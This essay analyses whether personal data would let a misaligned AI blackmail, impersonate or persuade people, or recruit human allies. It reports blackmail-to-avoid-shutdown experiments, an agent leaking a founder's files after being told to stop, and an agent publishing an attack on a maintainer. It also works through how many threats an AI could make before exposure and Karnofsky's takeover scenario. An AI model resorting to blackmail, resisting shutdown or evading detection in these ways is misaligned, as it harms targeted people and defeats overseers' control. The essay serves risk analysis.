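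An AI that could read messages or listen to calls would be much closer to the all-seeing player in the chess variant. To do that, it would have to hack into systems or be given access as part of a job. It would also need some way to act on what it learned, just as Black needs its queen and two rooks to win and could not win with only a king, even while seeing the whole board.

People can also hide their pieces again by concealing their plans and movements. The source of the analogy recommends giving decision-makers secure rooms and channels, so that the AI must prepare for many possible plans. Anyone can leave a phone at home, so that its location data suggests they stayed in. Switching it off is riskier, because the gap in the data may stand out.

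Iran's experience suggests that giving up phones to avoid being tracked is possible but hard to keep up. After the first strikes of June 2025, Iran ordered bodyguards to carry only walkie-talkies. At least one group disobeyed, and Israel struck a bunker during a meeting of the national security council, though none of the top officials died. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that later restrictions hindered them only temporarily, because guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended.

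Hiding has drawbacks as well. Khamenei's son and successor, who was badly injured in the strike that killed his father, has been largely isolated for his own protection and makes decisions only from time to time. Ynetnews reports that American commanders have considered ordering some troops in the Middle East to surrender their phones, which would make it harder for them to stay in touch with their families. A group of engineers could put up with such drawbacks for the few days it might take to plan a shutdown. But until they suspected the AI, they would carry their phones like everyone else.

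## Would leaked secrets let an AI blackmail or impersonate people?

A location record may hint at a secret, but a leaked file can state it outright, because people tell therapists, employers and dating sites things they tell nobody else. An AI could threaten to reveal anything in the file that the target wants hidden. It could also pose as a friend or colleague the target trusts, if the file contains names and details that make a message believable. If the facts in the file match a bank's own records, the AI could use them to answer the questions the bank asks before it opens an account.

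### What makes a secret usable

A blackmailer needs a secret and someone whose reaction to it the target fears, such as a spouse, whom a people-search record may name. But a blackmailer can't use personal data to convince the target that giving in will keep the secret safe.

A blackmailer who uses a leaked secret can't guarantee that it will stay hidden, because other people may have the same file. In July 2015 hackers copied the user records of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, and threatened to publish them unless the company closed the site. They wanted an action rather than money, as an AI often would. The company kept the site open, and in August the hackers released more than 60 gigabytes of data. After that, any stranger could threaten a user but couldn't promise to keep the secret hidden. Such a threat might still work on someone whose spouse had never looked at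 the files. A secret that an AI reads in an employer's email is more useful for blackmail, because few other people know it.

### Would an AI make the threat?

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments that tested 16 models from several companies in invented workplaces. In the best-known test, the model read a fictional company's email and learned that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. As Lawfare makes clear, these figures cover only five of the 16 models, each from a different company.

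The researchers had designed the scenario to produce this behaviour, leaving the model little choice but to accept replacement or make a threat. According to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*, they also acknowledged a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model that finds an affair and a shutdown side by side may infer that it is supposed to connect them. In a post quoted in the forum thread *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, wrote that he had gone through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude and was shocked that the same prompts then worked on every other leading model.

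Some critics thought the study misleading, and Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* shows that the argument continued into 2026. The more useful criticism came from people who reran the test. One critic rewrote the scenario so that the company and its staff behaved more plausibly, and Claude Opus 4 then blackmailed someone in only 1 of 30 runs, though it often told other employees about the affair. The results again changed greatly when he altered an instruction that told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

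Defenders of the experiment reply that it was only meant to show that such behaviour exists. Nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, and their training was supposed to prevent it even in a far-fetched story. That seems right, but it means that 96 per cent is not an estimate of how often a model would blackmail a real engineer. Models misbehaved more when they said they believed the situation was real. This counts against the idea that they were only playing along with a story, though a model's stated belief is weak evidence of what causes its behaviour.

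Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has received a perfect score on the same test, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the original problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with hardly any examples of a model using tools to act on its own. In an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including stories about scheming machines.

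A low score on a well-known blackmail test is weaker evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere if its developer trained for the test, so how the developer lowered the score matters as much as the score itself. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios similar to the tests. Its average rate of misconduct across blackmail and two other tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI only advised people facing ethical dilemmas, and the model trained on these also did better on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved far more often than later models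 in situations unlike its training.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in newer models and found several. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a payment to himself. In some runs it helped him. In another it passed facts from his files to a lawyer, then warned his investors after he had told it to stop. Its motive was better than a blackmailer's, but it still used private files against the person who had given it access.

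They also describe a real case in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then openly published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind, and it needed no stolen secret to do so.

These studies are about models' willingness, and a misaligned AI might be willing regardless of what today's models do. The blackmail test is more informative about the role of data, because the models recognised the value of an embarrassing fact in ordinary office email without being told to look for one. But their target was fictional, so the test could not measure whether a threat would work.

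### What extortionists have done with AI

Criminals have already used AI to do much of the work of extortion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and religious institutions. He threatened to publish the data unless they paid. The agent helped decide which data to take, studied victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote demands of between $75,000 and $500,000 that mentioned the regulations each victim might have broken.

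The person who directed this campaign chose extortion as the aim and gave the agent standing instructions and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. The case therefore shows that a model could do much of the skilled work in 2025, but not that it would have started by itself. The sums are what the criminal demanded, not records of what anyone paid.

The agent mostly threatened organisations, but it also drafted plans that listed individuals as further targets, including one charity-like organisation's major donors, whose gifts it proposed to reveal. A large leak becomes useful to an AI with a specific aim when the AI picks out the few people worth threatening.

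Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Shao's *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (2026) describes one in which attackers took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a software provider and AI agents did nearly all the work. Humans seem to be doing a shrinking share of the work, although Anthropic chose its most notable cases. It also gave no figures for how much misuse it detects overall (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

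Anthropic could notice these criminals because they were using its models. An AI that attempted extortion while running on its developer's computers would face the same monitoring. If it had copied itself elsewhere, it would avoid that monitoring but would still have to deal with its victims.

### The Vastaamo case

The best evidence on how victims respond to mass blackmail comes from a Finnish case that involved no AI. In 2018 a hacker broke into the database of Vastaamo, a private psychotherapy provider, and copied the treatment records of about 33,000 patients. Two years later he demanded 40 bitcoins, then worth roughly €450,000, from the company and published hundreds of patients' records a day to pressure it. When the company didn't pay, he emailed roughly 30,000 patients and demanded about €200 from each, rising to €500 if they delayed.

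Only about one victim in a thousand seems to have paid. Prosecutors later charged Aleksanteri Kivimäki with more than 21,000 attempted extortions but only 20 completed ones, though other victims may have paid without telling the police. At €500 each, 20 payments would have come to €10,000, less than a fortieth of what he had asked of the company.

The patients had good reasons not to pay. The theft was national news, so they could talk to the police and to one another without explaining themselves. The blackmailer had already published some of the records, and paying him would not have removed the copies. In February 2023, French police arrested Kivimäki, who was living under a false identity. A Finnish court convicted him in 2024, and he was later freed pending appeal.

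An AI would probably have more success blackmailing one carefully chosen patient than Kivimäki had with 30,000. It could pick someone able to help it, make the threat privately and demand something less damaging to the victim than exposure. But complying would be riskier than paying the €200 Kivimäki demanded. An engineer who delays a shutdown risks her job and perhaps prosecution, and the AI could then make another demand.

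### How many threats could an AI make?

Every threat gives its target something to report. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the AI, and the risks are independent. The chance that the AI is still hidden after *n* threats is then 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. After 100 threats it is about 37 per cent. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Threats made | Still hidden if each has a 1% risk | 5% risk | 20% risk |
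|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |

An AI that tried mass blackmail would be unlikely to stay hidden. If one target in a thousand gave in, as in Finland, it would have to make about 1,000 threats to expect a single success. Even if each threat carried only a 1 per cent risk of exposure, the AI would have about one chance in 23,000 of making them all undetected. It would do much better with five well-chosen targets who each had a 20 per cent chance of giving in. It would then have a 67 per cent chance of at least one success and, at the same risk per threat, a 95 per cent chance of staying hidden.

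However, 1 per cent is probably too low for most people. A target who refuses has good reason to tell an employer or the police, and staff in sensitive jobs are often trained to report such approaches. If four targets in five refuse and half of those report the threat, each threat carries a 40 per cent risk, and the AI has only an 8 per cent chance of staying hidden after five. To keep the risk near 1 per cent, it would need to find people who fear exposure so much that they stay silent even when they refuse, and a leaked file that may contain someone's secret seldom shows how that person would react.

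The risk also continues after a target gives in. A coerced engineer with a 1 per cent chance each week of confessing or getting caught has a 41 per cent chance over a year. But risks that share a cause are less damaging than the table suggests. If the main danger is that investigators can trace the AI's messages at all, a hundred threats may be little riskier than ten.

The AI's demands can also expose it. A demand for money looks like ordinary crime, but a demand to postpone the shutdown of a particular model points to that model. The AI might pretend to be a foreign spy or a business rival, or ask for a favour with no obvious link to itself, but concealing its identity this way would limit what it could request. An AI that already held power could threaten people openly, and a reputation for carrying out its threats would help it.

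### Posing as someone the target trusts

Impersonation largely avoids this problem because the target doesn't know anything is wrong. The usual method is *phishing*, sending a deceptive message to get someone to click a link, reveal a password or approve a request. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to one person, using details from personal data, such as a colleague's name or a current project, to make the request look routine.

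*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to compare personalised and generic messages. The researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. If a web search for an employee's email address found anything, small AI models running on the researchers' own hardware wrote a profile of that person and then a personalised email. Employees with no search results got generic messages, as did a few hundred of those with results. A researcher with phishing experience also wrote personalised emails to 100 people by hand.

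| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personalised, written by a person | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0 per cent, because they divided by emails sent in that case, and conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates the effect of the data, because everyone who got a personalised email had public information available, while most people who got a generic one did not, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Among people who did have public information, about 6 per cent clicked on a generic email, so personalisation less than doubled the click rate for this group.

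More data did not help the AI. People with short or medium-length profiles clicked on 12 to 13 per cent of its personalised emails, but those with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3 per cent, barely more than the 5 to 6 per cent who clicked on generic ones. The researchers found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift away from the facts that would have made a message convincing. The human author worked from the same kind of public pages, with seven minutes per person, and got more than twice as many clicks. The models seem to have had enough data but used it poorly, a problem that stronger models may already have overcome.

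*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved, suggests the real danger is greater because the models were simple and the employees had been warned and trained. But the university let the emails through its spam filter, which a real attacker could not count on. The AI's emails cost about three cents each.

An earlier and much smaller experiment found that AI could match human experts at phishing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got clicks from 12 per cent of recipients, while human experts' emails and fully automated AI emails each got clicks from 54 per cent. AI emails produced with a person's help got clicks from 56 per cent. With about 25 people in each group, one more click changes a rate by about four percentage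 points, so the three higher rates are indistinguishable.

The high rates are partly due to the volunteers, who were mostly connected to universities and had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. According to a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, the experts sent everyone in their group the same message about a research project, based on little more than the fact that they were students or researchers. The AI had information about individual projects and collaborators but did no better, so knowing roughly who someone was may have been enough for this audience.

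Neither experiment used leaked or private data. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) came closer by asking 180 American workers for details that an outsider might not find, including a colleague's name and a shared project. An AI then wrote emails with four levels of detail, from the workplace alone to everything the worker had provided. With each extra level, the odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose by 28 per cent, roughly doubling from the first level to the last. The workers knew that every message was fake and only said what they would do. Their ratings of how convincing the messages were rose by just 2.4 points out of 100 per level.

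The workers' explanations matter more here than their ratings. They found a message credible when its details were correct and suited their jobs. Wrong or vague details made them suspicious, as did a request through an unusual channel. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) likewise found that people were less suspicious of AI-written emails that seemed more personal. An AI that relied on an outdated job title from a data broker could therefore do worse than one that used no personal details. Recent company email would be far more useful than an old leak, because it shows who normally asks whom for what.

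An attacker often needs only one person to respond. At a 10 per cent click rate, 20 emails have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one click. If somebody reports an email, the company will probably suspect a criminal because ordinary phishing is so common, so a failed attempt is much less dangerous to the AI than a failed threat. After clicking, the target may still have to enter a password or approve a login, and an organisation that confirms important requests through a second channel can stop the AI even if its message was perfect.

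### Passing identity checks

Some organisations confirm a customer's identity by asking for facts that a stranger should not know. Large leaks have weakened these checks. The file stolen from the data broker National Public Data reportedly contained names, current and past addresses, birth dates, phone numbers and Social Security numbers, which a clerk might ask for.

Leaked facts are much less help when a bank also requires a live photograph that matches an identity document. Every model failed at this step in AISI's 2025 test. A leak may include a passport scan, but an AI would still have to produce a live photograph that matches it.

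An AI trying to open an account has an advantage over a blackmailer, because almost anyone's identity will do. If each attempt had a 1 in 200 chance of success, an AI with 200 stolen identities would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Large datasets are therefore useful even when they are full of errors, since the AI can discard the records that fail. However, banks can link repeated attempts that come from the same device or follow the same pattern, so earlier failures could make later attempts less likely to succeed. The person whose identity the AI used might also notice an unfamiliar account.

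The same method could get an AI a job. Anthropic reported in 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. Many seemed unable to write basic code or a professional message without it. In effect, Claude was already doing much of the work, but an AI without human help would also have to pass interviews and identity checks on its own. If it could, it would have a salary and an employee's access to company systems without having to threaten anyone.

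## Do advertising profiles make an AI more persuasive?

A deceptive email succeeds if its target clicks before thinking. Persuasion is harder, because the target has to consider an argument and come to agree with it. But someone who sincerely agrees has no reason to report the AI. An AI that could talk an official out of a new restriction, or convince an engineer that a shutdown would be a mistake, would therefore be less likely to be reported than one that used blackmail.

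### A model of one person or a model of people

In 2023 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued in *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* that personal data would help an AI manipulate people. The writer reasoned that a manipulator needs a good simulation of its target, and that more data about a person would improve the simulation. The writer also thought a superhuman AI could easily join separate databases into one file per person, after hacking companies or buying data through shell companies. *Artificial Influence* (2023) raised a similar worry, that personalised persuasion at scale could be a "dramatic force multiplier".

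Several people who replied to the post doubted that a file on each person would matter much. One said that even if an AI can't model you in particular, keeping your own records private protects you very little if it can build a good enough general model of human behaviour from the millions of people who don't guard their data. The commenter thought extra privacy might still be worthwhile for small groups linked to critical assets. The post's writer agreed, and counted the minds of AI alignment researchers among those assets.

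Another commenter, who had worked for years on machine learning for advertising, said that most people fall into groups and that a strategy tailored to a group can manipulate its individual members. If that is right, an AI needs only enough data to tell which group someone belongs to.

A third reply was that an AI learns less from each new record than from the one before. The commenter guessed that learning follows a roughly logarithmic curve, so that going from 1 record to 2 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If that is right, the first 500 of 1,000 records would provide about 90 per cent of the benefit. Someone who starts to protect their privacy at thirty would already have revealed most of what an AI could learn from their records, unless their views change enough to make the old records misleading.

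The post originally cited Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook data on tens of millions of people and claimed it could target voters by personality. The writer withdrew the example after a commenter objected that, judging by experiments with real political advertising, the firm's data were far too crude to have had any effect. Another commenter noted that the firm had a reason to exaggerate its influence, because doing so attracted clients. Someone else correctly replied that none of this shows microtargeting can't work. Cambridge Analytica is poor evidence that microtargeting works, but a better system with better data might succeed where it did not.

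### GPT-4 in debate

The best-known evidence that personal facts help an AI persuade people comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated online for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents, both human and AI, could see six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

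When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than against a human who lacked the facts. This means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4 per cent of the time when they were not equally persuasive. The same facts did not measurably help human debaters.

The 81.2 per cent figure combines the benefit of the facts with GPT-4's general skill at arguing, so it is easy to misread. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for instance, cites it as evidence that personalisation is decisive, without mentioning that the comparison was with humans. Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates their benefit. The odds were 48.7 per cent higher with the facts, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.9 per cent lower to 127.6 per cent higher. GPT-4 with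 the facts would therefore do better in about 60 per cent of unequal pairs, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 69 per cent.

The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error, and urged caution about attributing the result to personalisation. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

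### Larger experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

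They tried three ways of using personal information. One was to tell the model the participant's starting opinion and the reasons the participant had given for it. Another was to train models on past conversations together with those opinions and nine demographic and political facts. The third used a second model to choose whichever reply it predicted would work best on that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and it never added more than one. Other changes mattered more:

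| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

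The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation increased the effect by only about 5 per cent. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion, so personalisation added roughly as much as one or two more claims. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations of model and method were false. A misaligned AI might mislead people anyway, but a well-informed official could notice the errors.

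These results no longer conflict with those of Salvi and colleagues, whose corrected estimate is uncertain enough to include a gain this small. Two other experiments had similar results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader, even when it used more attributes. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that neither tailored messages nor interactive conversations were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message, which moved attitudes by a few percentage points.

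For political opinions, the evidence supports the commenter who thought a general model of people might be enough. AI models can shift opinions without data about the person, mostly by offering many relevant facts about the issue. There is less support for the idea that an AI gains a lot by knowing someone's group, since demographic facts also added little to persuasion.

### What the experiments may have missed

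The first GPT-4 microtargeting study left some people unconvinced that tailoring fails, including those who ran it. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) wrote that they had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and that their result might be a lower bound. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 had inaccurate ideas about what small demographic groups believe, and a newer model might have more accurate ones. In November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* still described the evidence on tailoring as divided.

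Age and education are also weak predictors of what would change someone's mind. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) argues that fixed attributes miss people's values, and tries to infer more useful information from their past writing. Personality may be a better guide than demographics. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched readers' personalities, though the effect on each reader was small.

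None of these experiments gave an AI a real advertising profile, with years of app use, purchases and visits to places, so such a profile could have a larger effect. But Hackenburg and Tappin's team gave models each participant's own explanation of their opinion, which is more directly relevant than what most advertisers have, and still saw almost no benefit.

An AI can also get personal information by asking for it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes conversations in which GPT-4 responded to conspiracy theories that participants believed. Their belief fell by about 21 per cent, and the effect was still present two months later. GPT-4 got the information it needed from the participants, who had described the theory and why they believed it. A stored profile would help most when the AI can send only one message and cannot ask questions first.

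An appeal tailored to a wrong profile can be less persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic charity appeals with appeals tailored to the reader and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person. Correct tailoring raised donations in one of two studies, but wrong tailoring did worse than a generic appeal in both. If a wrong profile weakens an appeal as much as a right one strengthens it, an AI needs profiles that are right more than half the time for tailoring to help on average. Many of the brokers' labels that Neumann and colleagues tested were not that accurate.

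The survey also mentions an experiment in which AI-generated stand-ins for participants predicted that a personalised chatbot would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour. But the personalised chatbot had no significant effect on real participants compared with one that was not personalised. An AI that rehearsed its arguments on simulated officials might similarly overestimate how well those arguments would persuade the real ones.

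### Weeks of contact

An AI might persuade someone over many conversations even if it couldn't in one. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice every day for five days. The AI remembered earlier conversations with some of them, had a profile of others based on a long questionnaire about their personality, hobbies and life events, and had no personal information about the rest. People's sense that the AI was competent, useful and close to them depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation, though personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The study did not test whether the AI could change their opinions, but it suggests that an AI may not need a profile of someone to become a familiar adviser.

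Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change political opinions. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 people use it for four weeks, and then secretly instructed it to argue with some of them about universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants who already used another AI could bring over a document describing their preferences, so the chatbot started with some information about them.

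After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open conversation about the subject moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The hidden arguments shifted support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

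The main problem was that the chatbot rarely found a chance to raise the subject. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to influence never saw the subject mentioned. Those who did see it changed their opinions much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Participants also became more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.128 standard deviations. This effect was larger than the effect on their opinions, which makes the method a poor choice for an AI that needs to stay unnoticed.

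Hidden persuasion works better when people have come to the AI for help with the decision it is trying to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers who used chatbots that subtly promoted sponsored products chose a sponsored product 29 to 51 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. An AI that already advises an official on AI policy would have a similar opportunity because of its job, regardless of what data it held.

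The effect of persuasion also fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI conversations initially moved attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, but the effect was only 1.9 points when researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. An AI that needed lasting support would therefore have to keep talking to people, though the fading wouldn't matter if it only needed to influence a vote next week.

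### Choosing whom to approach

Personal data may be more useful for deciding whom to approach than for deciding what to say. Suppose 1 per cent of people are open to what an AI wants, and it can persuade one in ten of them and nobody else. If it approaches people at random, it needs about 1,000 attempts for each success. Personalising its message would cut that to about 950 if it made the message 5 per cent more persuasive, roughly the gain in the large British experiment.

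Suppose a profile correctly flags 90 per cent of the people who are open and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Because few people are open, only about 15 per cent of the flags would be right, which would make the profile a poor basis for a tailored message. But the AI would need to approach only about 65 flagged people for each success. If each approach carried a 1 per cent risk of exposure, the AI would have about an even chance of staying hidden through 65 approaches and almost no chance through 950.

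The result depends on whether any data that brokers sell can predict openness well enough. If a profile flagged only half of those who are open and a quarter of everyone else, the AI would still need about 500 approaches and would almost certainly be caught.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports one finding in favour of selection. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, a short conversation with an AI made people more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points on average in the first and 19.7 in the second. The increase was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, whereas changes in opinion were concentrated among those who did not. The persuasion strategy made relatively little difference to signing. In the second experiment,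 the best of eight strategies raised it by 23.7 points and the worst by 16.2.

An AI trying to get people to act would therefore benefit from finding those who already sympathise with its aim, or with a cause it pretends to serve. But the researchers identified sympathisers by asking people directly, not by buying profiles. Signing a petition is also a small favour compared with delaying a shutdown. The experiments found no correlation between how well an approach changed opinions and how well it produced action, so the weak effect of tailoring on opinions may not predict its effect on behaviour.

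Evidence from advertising gives little support to the idea that profiles can find persuadable people. Advertisers can use data to reach a particular group. The platforms tested in Australia, for example, reached men aged 25 to 54 about twice as often as chance would have. But reaching people with an advertisement doesn't show that it changed what they did. High sales among the people an advertiser targets are also weak evidence, because good targeting picks out people who were about to buy anyway.

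Controlled experiments avoid that problem, and their results for politics give little reason to expect a receptive minority. Velez and colleagues cite a set of 59 experiments in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of who received them. If almost everyone responds about equally weakly, choosing the audience makes ads little more persuasive. They also cite a microtargeting study in which targeted and random messages both shifted opinions on basic income, but only targeted messages clearly shifted opinions on an immigration policy.

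Their own experiment directly tested selecting people by their behaviour. They used each person's first four weeks of conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The chatbot tried to persuade the third of people with the most predicted openings in 2.4 times as many conversations as the third with the fewest. But the first group's opinions moved no more than the second's.

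People probably differ more in their willingness to help an AI than in their response to a campaign advertisement. Most would refuse outright, and a few might agree readily because they admire the technology, resent their employer or need money. A profile could contain hints of any of these motives, but nobody has tested whether commercial data can predict who would help.

Selecting receptive people also requires having enough people to choose from. An AI that could use any of 10,000 cloud administrators might benefit greatly from a rough way to identify the receptive ones, but if only five engineers can shut it down, it may have to persuade one who isn't receptive. It could spend months studying her messages and learning which colleagues she trusts, which is far more intensive than anything these experiments tested. She would also have far more reason to resist than a paid volunteer giving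 an opinion on school uniforms.

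## What would human collaborators give an AI that data cannot?

If one of those five engineers took the AI's side, she could log in with her own password, tell her colleagues that some odd network traffic was a test, and drive to the data centre to plug in a cable. Records about her could do none of this, though they might have helped the AI to choose her. From then on, the AI would depend on what she did.

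### What people supply

Human collaborators could take *physical action* for an AI without a body. Data centres need people to replace failed parts, repair cooling systems and guard the doors. Machines already do some physical work, such as welding cars and flying over battlefields, and an AI that controlled them would not need people for those jobs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how a few people could use AI to seize power, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run. Mass production could bring that below $1, but robots would need to improve significantly to match people at every task. An AI can also buy physical work from a courier or repair firm that serves any customer, which still counts as acting without human help.

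Owning property or making a contract requires a *legal identity*, which an AI agent lacks. A lawyer explains in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* that when an agent posts a job and a person accepts, the contract has to belong to someone else, such as the developer or the account owner. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described a company that replaces its workers and managers with machines and buys back its own shares until it has no owners, and he argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this. Software can already do many of the jobs in such a company, and Scientific American describes a start-up where everyone but the founder is an AI agent. But somebody still has to set the company up, and an AI that did so under a stolen name could lose everything when the real person noticed.

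Software has gone furthest in replacing human collaborators as a source of *credentials and inside access*, because companies now give AI agents many of the permissions their staff have. An AI without those permissions would still want a person with inside access, such as a key to the server room, and so would an AI whose company requires a human to approve important changes.

*Authority over others* is harder to replace. A chief executive can tell people to postpone a shutdown, and most will obey without asking for proof. Some AIs now manage people too, but only as long as a human employer backs them.

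People also provide cover, an innocent explanation for what the AI is doing. Investigators who find a warehouse full of computers will ask who owns it, and a businessman with a lease and a plausible story might satisfy them. An AI inside a company can create some cover itself by doing its normal job well or faking records of its work.

### Karnofsky's case for human allies

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes explains why AIs might want human allies even if they could do any job a person can do from a computer. He imagines AIs with human-like abilities that all cooperate against humanity. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. These copies would be vulnerable because most would run on servers in a few places, which people could attack or switch off once they understood what was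 happening.

The AIs would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment without interruption. Human allies could rent or buy it for them. The AIs might offer these allies valuable inventions in return for their help, deceive or threaten them, or sincerely promise to treat them better once AIs were in charge. Because the site would officially belong to people, the authorities would struggle to recognise the danger. It could then grow until governments hesitated to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

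Allies are only one of the routes Karnofsky describes. The AIs might exploit security holes in their own company's servers and use them as a headquarters while appearing to work on the company's products. Or they might already operate enough military drones to defend some territory. He offers all of this as speculation, and he assumes from the start that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate.

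Later in 2022, a critic of the essay found takeover plausible but doubted that hundreds of millions of AIs could become useful so quickly. Once a new drug or machine has been designed, someone still has to build it, test it, get it approved and sell it, and much of that work involves dealing with people. If the critic is right, AIs would need human labour for longer than the essay suggests.

But the critic also thought that AIs might not have to recruit anyone. If the United States and China each feared that the other would win a race to build advanced AI, their governments might build fortified sites with their own power supplies and put the AIs there. The staff would be isolated and more worried about foreign enemies than about the AIs, and they would knowingly give the AIs a safe base, believing they were serving their country. The AIs would not need to manipulate anyone or use personal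 data to get it.

### Could an AI keep power without people?

An AI that destroyed human society before it could replace human workers would soon lose electricity, because power stations need fuel and repairs. Its chips would also wear out. Some writers on AI risk conclude that a lasting takeover requires robots that can run power plants, mines and chip factories. One guesses that an AI secretly in charge of a country would need about a year to build them, and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. Other countries might notice and attack before it finished.

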